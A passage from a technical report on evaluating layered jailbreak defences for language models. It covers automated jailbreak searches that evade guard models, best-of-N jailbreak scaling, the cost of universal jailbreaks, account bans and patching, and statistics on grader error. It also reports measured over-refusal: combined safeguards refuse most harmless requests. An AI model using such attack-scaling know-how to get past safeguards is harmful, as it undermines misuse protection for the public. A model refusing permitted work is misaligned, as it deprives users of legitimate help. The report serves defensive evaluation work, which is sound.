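| Guard model | 3% | 19% |
| Instruction to refuse | 75% | 7% |
| Vote over altered copies | 65% | 19% |

With so few tries, the second search did much worse than the first against the unprotected model and six of the seven safeguards. Against the seventh, the guard model, it did about six times as well as the first. The guard model flagged most of the first search's prompts as jailbreak attempts but classified many of the second's as harmless.

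In the second search, 81% of attempts failed with the guard model in place, and 78% failed against the unprotected model. Alotaibi and Ahmed say the guard is still useful against this search because of the 81% figure, but by comparison with the unprotected model, it stopped very little. The comparison is slightly unfair to the guard, because searches against a safeguard started from prompts already found for the unprotected model and so had more tries in total. Even so, an operator who had seen only the first result would expect far more protection than the guard provided against the second search.

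The instruction to refuse shows the opposite pattern. It looked worthless against the first search, but it cut the second search's success rate by about two-thirds. Someone who used the first search to decide which safeguards to keep would have removed it.

These figures show how combined safeguards could make up for each other's weaknesses. The guard model held the first search to 3%, and the instruction held the second to 7%. If those were the highest rates each search could reach, and if the safeguards behaved the same way together, an attacker who used only one of the two searches could succeed at most 7% of the time against the pair. Neither condition is certain. The instruction changes what the model writes, and the guard checks the model's answers as well as the requests, so an evaluator would have to attack the pair to find out whether the 7% limit holds.

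The number of searches matters as well as their variety. On Llama-2, the first search found no way past all seven safeguards in 300 attempts. Alotaibi and Ahmed say they found no successful attack within the limit they had set, and don't claim that the true success rate is zero. A longer search or a different kind of attack might well have succeeded.

### False refusals and layers that change the answer

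The evidence for interaction is much stronger on harmless requests. Separate tests on Vicuna suggested that the seven safeguards would refuse 60 of 100 requests, but the assembled system refused 83. Luck in a search can't explain the gap because nobody was searching for prompts. Every test used the same 100 requests, and the gap was the same in all three repeats.

The separate results underestimated how many harmless requests the assembled system would refuse. If the safeguards had refused harmless requests independently, together they would have refused 81%. They often refused the same ones, which lowered the prediction to 60%, but assembling the safeguards cancelled that reduction. On another set of 400 harmless requests, chosen to test for over-refusal, 90% were refused by at least one safeguard when tested separately, while the assembled system refused 398 (99.5%).

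Alotaibi and Ahmed trace the extra refusals to the two safeguards that change the model's input: the instruction to refuse and the vote over four altered copies of the request. The model may answer a harmless request despite the instruction, and may answer most of the altered copies without it, but may refuse when the instruction and altered text are combined. The vote can then turn a few extra refusals among the copies into a refusal of the whole request. The instruction also affects the probes because it changes the internal activations they read.

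An interaction of this kind could also help an attacker. The vote is supposed to work because changing a few characters usually breaks a jailbreak, so the model refuses most of the copies. But if the model's refusals are also easy to disrupt, the changes might turn refusals into answers. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested this on Llama-2 by giving it the same 100 prompts with and without the vote. 53 prompts produced a harmful answer with the vote, compared with 42 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but it is a reason not to assume that adding a layer can only make a system safer.

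When layers interact, their order matters too, so the same seven safeguards in a different order would need their own tests. Luo and Han see a related problem in their own method, which chose the best defences at each stage and then combined them. This finds the best overall system only if the stages don't affect each other. Two defences with lower individual scores might work better together than the two that scored highest alone.

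An operator also has to weigh the results for attacks against those for harmless requests. For the first search on Vicuna, the choice looks like this:

| System | Successful attacks | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 74% | 8% |
| Guard model alone | 3% | 26% |
| The other six safeguards | 57% | 82% |
| All seven | 2% | 83% |

Adding the other six safeguards to the guard model lowered the first search's success rate by at most about one percentage point and more than tripled the number of harmless requests refused. This favors using the guard model alone against the first search, the only one the table covers. The second search got past the guard model in 19% of attempts. It got past at least one of the other six, the instruction to refuse, less often, so a smaller combination of safeguards might be worth the additional refusals of harmless requests. To choose one,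 the operator would have to run both attacks and the harmless requests against each complete system under consideration.

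## Should the residual be counted per attempt, per request or per attacker?

A residual attack success rate can describe a single attempt, a request repeated many times, or everything one attacker does. Each automated search in the previous section tried many prompts for a harmful request but counted as a single attempt. Counting every prompt separately would probably have made the success rates far lower, even though the attacker would have received the same answers.

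### Three systems with the same per-attempt rate

Suppose three systems each let through 1% of harmful attempts, for different reasons:

- System A has no filters, and its model complies with any harmful request one time in 100, at random.
- System B has an input filter that always passes the same 10% of requests. The model complies with those one time in ten, at random.
- System C has an input filter that always passes the same 1% of requests, and the model complies with them every time.

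An attacker now repeats each request word for word. The table gives the share of requests that get a harmful answer at least once:

| Attempts per request | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.5% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 10% | 1% |

Repeating the same request eventually defeats system A completely but doesn't help against system C. The filters' verdicts don't change, so only the model's random variation gives the attacker another chance. Rewording the request also gives the filter another chance to miss it, which could make systems B and C behave more like A.

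If each attempt at a request succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Averaging over all requests gives

share of requests answered within k attempts = 1 − E[(1 − p)^k]

where E is the average over the distribution of p. A test with one attempt per request estimates only the average of p, which is 1% for all three systems. For a given average, the share is highest when every request has the same p, as in system A. Unequal difficulty made layers more likely to fail together, which helped the attacker. Here it makes repeated attempts at a request more likely to fail together, which helps the defender.

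If the attacker instead tries 100 different requests, chosen at random, once each, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% for all three systems. The right estimate therefore depends on whether the attacker wants one particular answer or would be satisfied with any of a hundred.

### How success grows with repetition

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) resubmitted each of 159 harmful requests with small random changes until one version worked or they reached 10,000 attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of the requests when each was sent once, unchanged. With the random changes, 41% succeeded within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. The models tested are now old, and the team switched off the optional safety filter on Google's models, so the figures are a poor guide to current layered systems.

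The growth followed a regular pattern, which Hughes and colleagues described with a power law:

−ln(success rate) ≈ a × N^(−b)

Here N is the number of attempts, and a and b are constants fitted to each model. Fits to only the first 1,000 attempts predicted the success rate of text attacks at 10,000 attempts with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. The predictions were consistently too low for the models on which the attack eventually succeeded most often.

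Grading errors accumulate across attempts, as successes do. If a grader wrongly labels one harmless answer in 1,000 as a jailbreak, a request that fails 1,000 times has a 63% chance of being counted as a success. Hughes and colleagues therefore reviewed by hand every answer the grader had flagged.

The power law is surprising because the chance that a single request keeps failing falls exponentially. If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 1%, the chance that all attempts fail is 37% after 100 attempts and about 0.004% after 1,000. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced the slower decline of the average across requests to the hardest requests. For example, if p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of requests still failing after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), or 1% after 99 attempts and 0.1% after 999. Easy requests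 succeed early, and the remaining failures come from requests with p close to zero.

Schaeffer and colleagues proved that a power law appears when the density of requests with per-attempt success rates near zero also follows a power law. They used this result to explain an exception in the 2024 data. Every request to Llama 3 8B, a small open model, succeeded within the budget, so no group of very hard requests slowed the average decline, and failures fell faster than a power law predicts.

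A forecast therefore depends heavily on requests that haven't succeeded yet. A request that has failed 100 times may be impossible, or it may succeed one time in 200, in which case 100 failures in a row would still happen 61% of the time. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, deal with this by assuming that p follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Their main forecast from n attempts to a larger number N is

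success at N ≈ 1 − (1 − success at n) × (n/N)^α

where α describes how many requests are very hard. If 60% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.3, about 80% should succeed within 1,000. In their tests, forecasts from 100 attempts to 1,000 had an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

Feng and colleagues also found that the number of attempts can change which attack has the higher success rate. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack had a lower success rate than another after a single attempt but a higher one by the fifteenth. Each fitted curve applies only to the attack, model, grader and requests used to produce it, so an evaluator who changes any layer has to fit the curve again.

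The power law may be only an approximation. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the exponent drifts upwards as attempts accumulate, which would make forecasts with a fixed exponent too low in the long run. A model with this drift, fitted to at most 100 variations of each request, predicted results at 10,000 on small open models. Biroli's theory covers random variations that don't depend on earlier answers and explicitly excludes attacks that improve a prompt step by step. An attacker who learns from each refusal could succeed sooner than any of these curves predict.

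### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

A deployed model may receive billions of requests, while a safety test usually contains hundreds or thousands. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures at deployment scale from a small test, without having to observe one first. They measured each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds with a specified harmful output. A query that has produced only refusals may still have a small, measurable probability of producing that output.

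If n queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ and each is sent once, then

chance of at least one harmful output = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Jones and colleagues call this the aggregate risk. Much of it often comes from a few unusually effective queries, so they forecast how the highest probability for any single query grows with the number of queries. They assume that the logarithm of that probability follows a power law, and they fit the curve to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

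Suppose the best query in 100 has a 10⁻⁶ probability of producing the harmful output, and the best in 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ probability. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase in queries, the best query in 10,000 will have a probability of about 0.2%, and the best in 100,000 about 1.7%. A test with 1,000 queries might never produce the harmful output, yet its results would suggest a substantial risk at a larger scale.

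Jones and colleagues tested this with automatically written queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability of a harmful output among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. In most of the tests, the harmful output was one particular sentence, whose probability takes little compute to calculate. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled whole answers and looked for a key word. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the best query would work more than half the time.

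A factor of ten is a wide margin for deciding whether to release a model. The method also assumes that future queries resemble those in the test, so it doesn't cover attackers who adapt. It seems best suited to estimating what many ordinary users might come across, or how often known types of attack will succeed at scale.

The best forecasting method also depends on whether underestimates or overestimates are worse. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared ways to estimate how often small models would output a particular word or part of a word, at probabilities as low as one in a billion. Methods that searched for text that triggered the event often found none and returned an estimate of zero. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily than overestimates, a method that tended to overestimate could beat a less biased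 one. Evaluators of dangerous jailbreaks have good reason to prefer overestimates.

### When one success changes the next attempt

All these formulas treat attempts as separate, but an attacker can reuse a prompt that has worked. When Hughes and colleagues resubmitted prompts that had succeeded once, about 20% of the new answers were harmful. At that rate, ten repetitions would give an 89% chance of at least one more success. An attacker who has found a working prompt therefore has a far higher chance of success on that request than during the search.

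A universal jailbreak extends this advantage to other requests. Suppose an attacker fails 2,000 times, then finds a technique that gets the system to answer 95 of the next 100 questions. The success rate is 4.5% over all 2,100 attempts, but it was zero before the discovery and 95% afterwards. A second attacker who copies the technique from a forum has a 95% success rate from the start. Reporting any one of these figures as the per-attempt rate would mislead some readers.

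A more useful measure is how much effort, time or money the first universal jailbreak takes. This measure counts the difficult search once and doesn't depend on how many questions the attacker asks later. Hours are a natural unit for human testers and dollars for automated attacks, provided the evaluator states the attacker's skills and tools.

### The price of a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, used money as the unit in July 2026. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them into 1,000 random attacks and 500 chosen by an experienced red teamer. All the attacks were fixed in advance.

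They tested the attacks on 360 harmful requests, 72 each on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. They first tried every attack on eight requests from each area. If an attack worked on at least half of the requests in an area, they tried it on 24 others, and if it passed that second test, on all 72. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in at least one area.

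| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost per random find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

The average cost is the total spent on testing a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found, which implies spending of about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. The average excludes the work of collecting the techniques and building the tools, which an attacker starting from nothing would also have to do.

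Counting per request would have changed the ranking. Timm and colleagues also submitted each of the 360 requests ten times without a jailbreak. Grok gave at least one harmful answer to 15 of the requests, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol to one each, and Claude Fable 5 to none. Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol tie by this count, although 18 of the 1,000 random attacks were universal jailbreaks for Gemini and none were for GPT-5.6 Sol.

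The dollar figures depend on the accounting method. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, gives $24 as the average cost of a universal jailbreak for Grok in the cyber area. Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost to an attacker who stops at the first universal jailbreak, has to confirm that it is reliable, and gains little from near-copies of the same idea. That estimate is $206 for the same model and area, or $954 if the attacker skips the cheap first screening. Cyber is Grok's cheapest area by the simple average, but by the $206 method it costs about twice as much as the chemical area. The ranking of the models stayed the same under every setting the team tried, so the comparison between models is more reliable than any single price.

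The graders probably missed some jailbreaks too. Compared with human labels, the automated graders missed 23.6% of successful answers and wrongly flagged 2.3% of unsuccessful ones. If they missed the same share for every attack, one that truly worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fail to qualify.

Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so they could calculate only a lower limit on the cost of finding one. If three in every 1,000 random attacks were universal jailbreaks, a test of 1,000 would find none only about 5% of the time. They therefore took three in 1,000 as the highest plausible share and estimated that searching until one turned up would cost about $14,000. They used the same limit for biology on Grok and Gemini, where they also found none.

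The $14,000 is an average, so an attacker could spend less. If three in 1,000 attacks worked, an attacker would have about a 28% chance of finding a working one for a third of the average cost. The limit also applies only to someone who picks attacks at random from this collection. An expert's choices worked about 12 times as often as random ones on Grok and about 26 times as often on Gemini.

Most importantly, Timm and colleagues left out iterative adaptive attacks because running them across the whole test would have cost too much. They acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the strongest models. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, says in The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that a determined expert needs weeks to break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The $14,000 figure is therefore a limit for one cheap search method,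 not the price of breaking these systems.

An attacker can also choose between models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that people refused by one model will probably try others. Better filters may therefore make one developer's model harder to attack without making the same answer much harder to get from another model.

### Bans, monitoring and patching

Developers can limit what an attacker does over time as well as what the system answers. They can close accounts that send suspicious requests, review conversations afterward, and retrain filters on newly discovered jailbreaks. These safeguards don't screen individual answers, so they aren't factors in the chain rule and don't appear in a per-attempt rate. But they affect how many attempts an attacker can make and how long a successful technique keeps working.

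Suppose each attempt succeeds independently 1% of the time, and the developer bans an account after 20 attempts. Each account has an 18% chance of success, so the attacker needs about 5.5 accounts on average. The expected cost is about $550 if every new account requires a $100 deposit that the user loses after a ban, or about $55 if a reseller offers working accounts for $10 each.

Gleave thinks bans are weak at present because resellers make them cheap to evade. He proposes a minimum deposit, which would make repeatedly replacing accounts more expensive without requiring users to prove their identity. Bans also depend on the other layers, because the provider notices an account only when something flags its requests. An input filter that records each block can therefore slow the search for a jailbreak, even if the attacker eventually finds one the filter misses.

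Patching matters most after an attacker has found a jailbreak. Suppose a universal jailbreak takes 40 hours to find, and the attacker needs 60 answers for a dangerous project and collects three a day. If the jailbreak keeps working, the attacker spends only those 40 hours searching. If the developer patches each jailbreak after a day and each new one also takes 40 hours to find, the attacker needs 20 jailbreaks, which take 800 hours. The per-attempt success rate on the first day is the same in both cases.

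The 800-hour figure is based on the assumption that the attacker can't ask all 60 questions on the first day. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar assumption, that experts judge a novice would not benefit from more than three answers a day. This seems reasonable when each question depends on the results of the last experiment, but it is doubtful for someone who already has a complete list of questions.

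### From red-team hours to an estimate of risk

Clymer and colleagues use measures of effort to build a safety case, a structured argument that the risk from a system stays below a stated threshold. In their example, novices want to use an AI assistant to cause large-scale harm. Red teamers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many each person has had answered after each hour of work.

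The developer doesn't ban the red teamers during this test, because constant bans would leave them less time to look for jailbreaks. Instead, it tells them when a ban would have happened and adds time to their score. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account. The developer patches the system during the main test, once a day or after every three fulfilled requests, so that a red teamer who finds a universal jailbreak can't use it on the whole set at once.

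The next step converts the extra hours into a lower chance of causing harm. Let a be the number of people who make a serious attempt each year, D the damage from a success, f(t) the distribution of the time they are willing to spend, and p(t) the chance of success after time t. Then

yearly risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The safeguards change p(t). If a person would make r requests at a rate of Q per month, and getting past the safeguards for those requests takes an extra time E(r), then

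p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

In other words, people make the same progress as they would with an unguarded assistant, but it takes them longer, and more of them give up first. In an invented example, 100 people make an attempt each year and evasion triples the time that everything takes:

| Time they will spend | People | Success with no assistant | Success with unguarded assistant | Success with guarded assistant |
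|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 80 | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 3 months | 15 | 0.1% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 9 months | 5 | 1% | 10% | 2% |
| Expected successes per year | | 0.065 | 0.96 | 0.13 |

The guarded assistant adds 0.065 expected successes a year to the 0.065 that would happen anyway, while an unguarded one would add 0.895. Multiplying these figures by D gives the expected damage.

Only E(r) comes from the red team, and even that has to be adjusted by experts for illegal methods that testers can't use, such as some ways of getting accounts. Experts estimate the number of attempts, the damage, the time people will spend and their chances without AI. They use tests of what the unguarded model can do to help estimate p_unguarded and Q. They also have to judge whether the requests are representative and whether the red teamers are at least as capable as real attackers.

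These judgements can matter as much as the measurements. If ten people were willing to spend nine months instead of only five people, and 75 were willing to spend only one month instead of 80, the guarded assistant would add 0.115 successes a year instead of 0.065, with the same safeguards. The number of attempts and the damage matter less when a developer compares two versions of its safeguards, because they multiply both results equally.

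Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but argue that it is generally still better than no model. It also lets readers challenge the assumptions. For instance, it counts only the time an attacker uses, not the money, yet their definition of a novice includes people with up to $30,000 to spend. Some of those people could afford the $14,000 search in FAR.AI's estimate.

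An average over red teamers can also hide the danger of a jailbreak that one person finds and everyone else copies. In the invented example, a free and lasting universal jailbreak would reduce E(r) to almost nothing and raise the added successes from 0.065 to 0.895 a year. Clymer and colleagues simulate this case and assume the developer needs up to a month to fix the problem or restrict access. In their example, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold after the jailbreak appears, because novices need a long time to finish a project. The argument would fail for a harm that someone could carry out in a few days, before the developer had finished a fix.

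## How precise can the measured rates be?

The forecasts and risk estimates in the previous section all start from counts of successful attacks, and for a well-defended system the count is often zero. Alotaibi and Ahmed's first search, for example, never got past all seven safeguards on Llama-2 in 300 attempts. The true success rate could still be well above zero. An attack that works one time in 200 would fail all 300 attempts in about 22% of such tests.

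### Zero successes in 300 attempts

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)^n. When all n do fail, the 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is about 1% for 300 attempts. The limit is approximately 3/n, so an evaluator who wants to show that the rate is below 0.1% needs about 3,000 attempts without a success. If one attempt succeeds, the evaluator needs about 4,700 in total.

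This limit applies only to the attack that the evaluator ran, with the same search budget.

When some attempts succeed, evaluators often use the two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval. If the true rate were at the lower limit, a count at least as high as the observed one would occur 2.5% of the time. If it were at the upper limit, a count at least as low would occur 2.5% of the time. For 40 successes in 1,000 attempts, the interval runs from 2.9% to 5.4%. For no successes in 300, its upper limit is 1.2% instead of 1%, because it allows a 2.5% chance of error on that side rather than 5%.

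Yang uses this interval for dangerous actions that get past more than one check. Of 560 actions, 7 got past both the rules and Claude Opus, which gives an interval of 0.5% to 2.6%. That includes the 1.4% predicted by multiplying the two checks' separate miss rates. Another 560-action comparison, of Claude Haiku and Claude Opus, found 29 that got past both, which gives an interval of 3.5% to 7.4%, far above the predicted 1.1%. So 560 actions are enough to tell the two pairs apart, but the better pair's true joint miss rate could still be less than half the measured rate or twice as high.

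### From three shares to one rate

The chain rule splits the residual attack success rate into three shares, and each has its own sampling error. If x of n attempts get past a layer, the squared relative error of that share is about 1/x − 1/n. For a product, the squared relative errors add up. In the invented case, the input filter passed 200 of 1,000 attempts, the model complied with 120 of those, and the output filter passed 40 of the 120 answers, so the sum is

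(1/200 − 1/1,000) + (1/120 − 1/200) + (1/40 − 1/120) = 1/40 − 1/1,000 = 0.024

Most of the terms cancel. The relative error is the square root of 0.024, or 15.5%, which gives a 95% range of about 3.0% to 5.4%. This is almost the same as the interval for 40 successes in 1,000 attempts, so splitting the rate into three shares doesn't make the estimate more precise. Its precision depends almost entirely on how many attempts get past the last layer.

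An evaluator might instead calculate an interval for each share, then multiply the three lower ends together and the three upper ends together. The result, 2.3% to 6.4%, is too wide because it assumes that all three estimates are far off in the same direction.

The share of answers that get through the output filter accounts for about 70% of the squared error because it was measured on only 120 answers. If the evaluator could test the filter on 1,200 answers of the same kind and a third again got through, the range for the whole system would narrow to between 3.3% and 4.8%, without any more attempts on the input filter or the model.

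### Too few attempts reach the last layer

The problem is much worse when the first layer is strong. If the input filter passes 1% of 1,000 attempts, ten reach the model. If the model complies with half of them, five answers reach the output filter. Even if that filter blocks all five, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is 45%. The evaluator would need about 60,000 attempts for 300 answers to reach the output filter.

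A shared-input measurement avoids this shortage by feeding the later layers directly, so the output filter judges 1,000 harmful answers instead of five. But the inputs have to resemble the attempts that would have survived the earlier layers. Suppose the output filter misses 20 of the 1,000 answers, or 2%, with a narrow interval of 1.2% to 3.1%. The requests that get past the input filter are probably the best disguised, however, and the output filter might miss 40% of the answers to those. The evaluator would then estimate a residual rate of 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.02, or 0.01%, when the true rate was 0.2%.

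The few real survivors can reveal the mistake. If two of the five got past the output filter, a 2% miss rate would be very hard to believe, because at that rate the filter would miss two or more of five less than 1% of the time. An evaluator who feeds the later layers directly should therefore also record what happens to the real survivors and compare the two results.

Alotaibi and Ahmed found a case in which the choice of inputs greatly changed the measured miss rate. On Llama-2, the probe in the middle of the network blocked 48 of 100 prompts from a search designed to evade it, so its miss rate appeared to be 52%. But the 48 blocked prompts were unfinished attacks, from requests for which the search never found a prompt that evaded the probe. The search against the unprotected model had succeeded on only one of those 48 requests. The probe blocked none of the 52 finished attacks, so its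 miss rate on them was 100%.

A safer way to get more survivors is to run the input filter alone on many more requests. A classifier usually needs much less compute than the main model, and this step needs no grader. At a pass rate of 1%, 100,000 requests would yield 1,000 survivors for the later layers. But they would be of little use if all 100,000 requests were rewordings of a few attacks.

### Rewordings of one attack

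If a filter recognises a technique, it will probably block most versions of it, and if the technique works, many versions will work. Attempts that share a technique or a request are therefore not independent. Survey statisticians allow for this with an approximate formula:

effective number of attempts = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the total number of attempts, m is the number in each group, and r is the correlation between results in the same group. Suppose an evaluator tries 30 techniques in 100 wordings each, and all 3,000 attempts fail. If r is 0.5, these attempts give about as much information as 59 independent ones, and the upper limit on the success rate is about 5%, instead of the 0.1% it would be if all 3,000 were independent. Even if r is 0.1, the limit is about 1.1%.

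Repeating an attack on the same requests has a similar effect. Alotaibi and Ahmed's 300 attempts on each system were three runs on the same 100 requests. For the 74% success rate against the unprotected Vicuna model, they give an interval of 69% to 79%, which assumes the attempts are independent. But with a correlation of 0.62 between runs, the 300 attempts give only about as much information as 134 independent ones, and the interval becomes roughly 67% to 81%. The wider interval is the right one for generalising to other requests of the same kind. For the same reason, the upper limit on the success rate against Llama-2 with the full set of safeguards is between 1% and 3%. It would be 3% if all three runs always gave the same result, because the test would then contain only 100 separate cases.

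Repeating the search on the same requests improves precision only up to a limit. With a correlation of 0.62 between repeats of the same request, 100 requests never provide more information than about 161 independent attempts, however often the evaluator repeats the search. New requests and new techniques add more information about how the system will perform elsewhere.

### When the grader is wrong

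Even with a huge number of independent attempts, an imperfect grader can make a low rate impossible to see. Suppose a grader catches 90% of successful jailbreaks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers. The table shows what it reports for 100,000 attempts against a model with no defence and against the full system:

| | No defence | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| True successes | 10,000 | 100 |
| True successes flagged | 9,000 | 90 |
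| Harmless answers flagged | 900 | 999 |
| True success rate | 10% | 0.1% |
| Reported success rate | 9.9% | 1.1% |

The grader's estimate is almost exact for the unprotected model but eleven times too high for the full system. The layers cut the success rate by a factor of 100, but an evaluator relying on this grader would report a factor of nine.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

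true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of successful jailbreaks the grader flags, here 0.90. Specificity is the share of harmless answers it doesn't flag, here 0.99. The formula recovers the true rate of 0.1% from the reported 1.089%.

In practice, the evaluator has to estimate both figures by comparing the grader's verdicts with human labels, and that adds error. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as

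[R(1 − R)/n + (1 − T)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + T² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

R is the reported success rate, T the corrected rate, and Se and Sp the grader's sensitivity and specificity. The grader has judged n attempts, and people have labelled m₀ harmless answers and m₁ successful ones to measure its accuracy. In the example, with n = 10,000, m₀ = 1,000 and m₁ = 100, the standard error of T is 0.37 percentage points, nearly four times the true rate of 0.1%. About nine-tenths of the variance comes from the limited sample of harmless answers. If the grader wrongly flagged ten of those 1,000, its true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%, and for most values in that range the corrected success rate would be very different from 0.1%, or even negative.

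People would have to label about 38,000 harmless answers to estimate the false-alarm rate to within 0.1 percentage points. Reading every answer that the grader flags takes much less work. In the example, they would read 1,089 of the 100,000 answers and find the 90 real successes. Dividing 90 by the sensitivity of 0.9 gives the correct total of 100. The evaluator still has to estimate the sensitivity, but an error in that estimate matters less. If the sensitivity were really 0.8, the total would be about 113.

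*Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automated judges for AI agents that handle transactions, argues that without independent human labels, a reported rate of 0% from a judge that flags nothing puts no upper limit on the true rate.

The grader might miss every success. If labels show that it catches one success in five, and it flags none of 3,000 independent attempts, the upper limit on the success rate is about 0.5%, five times as high as with a perfect grader.

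The correction also becomes unreliable when the grader is little better than guessing. It divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is then close to zero, so every error is magnified. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this is especially dangerous when an evaluator measures a grader's error rates on one model and reuses them for another. On biology exam questions, the divisor was 0.38 for a grader judging Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for the same grader judging Gemma 3 12B. Using one set of error rates for both models on these questions made the better model look worse, with high apparent confidence.

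An evaluator of layered defences could make the same mistake when comparing configurations. An instruction that encourages refusal may lead to hedged answers, and an output filter may cut answers short, so the grader's error rates could differ between configurations. Lee and colleagues show that error rates carry over to a new mix of answers if the grader's mistakes depend only on whether an answer is truly a success. That condition seems doubtful for jailbreaks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four graders with 6,642 human labels and found that their accuracy varied with the attack, the model and the topic, and was often close to chance. The human labels cover only answers that another automatic grader had flagged, which left out the easy refusals, so graders should do better on a full set of answers.

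### How repeatable are attacks, answers and grades?

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured several of these errors in their experiment. When they gave the same grader the same text twice, its verdicts differed in 4.7% of 6,474 pairs, even with the setting meant to remove randomness. They therefore had it judge each distinct answer five times and used the majority verdict wherever that text appeared.

The grader also refused to judge 240 of 8,003 answers. Most of these answers were substantial, and a second grader counted 167 of the 240 as successful jailbreaks. Treating every missing verdict as a failed attack would have lowered the first search's success rates by 7 to 9 percentage points for most of the safeguards.

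Most of the variation between runs came from the search for attacks rather than the grading. Two sets of verdicts on identical answers had an average correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.62 for two runs of the search against the unprotected model. Rerunning the same prompts changed 6.3% of the answers, which added a little more variation. When two tokens were almost equally likely, the choice between them could depend on tiny rounding differences, which varied with the other prompts the computer was processing at the same time. Answers that changed typically matched for 448 characters before diverging.

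One of the researchers also labelled 618 answers without seeing the grader's verdicts:

| Answers | Number | Human agreed with |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's five verdicts were split | 341 | the grader's majority, 56% |
| Grader declined to judge | 197 | the second grader, 77% |
| Grader's five verdicts were unanimous | 80 | the grader, 79% |

Agreement on the split verdicts was no better than chance. Even when all five verdicts matched, the human disagreed with them about one time in five, so asking the same grader repeatedly removes random variation but not its consistent mistakes. The human counted 494 of the 618 answers as successes, while the graders counted 402. Using the human labels raised the attack success rates by up to 6 points. Liu and colleagues found the opposite bias in a GPT-4 grader, so an evaluator can't assume grading errors always go in one direction.

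The human labels have limits too. One person assigned them, and gave the same label again for 93% of the 124 answers checked a second time. The sample was also deliberately chosen to include the hardest cases.

### A test plan

An evaluator can limit most of these errors by planning for them:

1. Fix the goals and the acceptable false-refusal rate before testing. The goals include the harmful requests, the standard for a successful answer and the treatment of anything a filter sends for review. Set the thresholds on harmless requests like those the system will receive. Alotaibi and Ahmed set one probe to block about 1% of a general collection of instructions, but it blocked 26% of the harmless requests in their main test.
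2. Run every configuration on shared inputs, including the one with no defence. Start with that one, using both harmful and harmless requests. If attacks on the unprotected model almost never succeed, or it already refuses most harmless requests, the test can show little about what the layers add.
3. Attack the assembled system, and give each configuration the same number of tries, the same time and the same starting prompts. Extra tries alone can raise the success rate, as Chouldechova and colleagues also point out, so unequal effort can look like a difference between defences.
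4. Repeat each attack at least three times, and record which model version produced each answer. After two runs on Llama-2, Alotaibi and Ahmed had a clear result that the third run overturned. In Yang's study, a provider used a different version of Claude Opus from the one requested in 50 of 112 batches.
5. Audit the grader separately for each configuration. Have people check every flagged answer if the rate is low, plus a random sample of the others, and count missing verdicts separately.
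6. Report the number of attempts and successes with an interval that allows for related attempts and grading errors.

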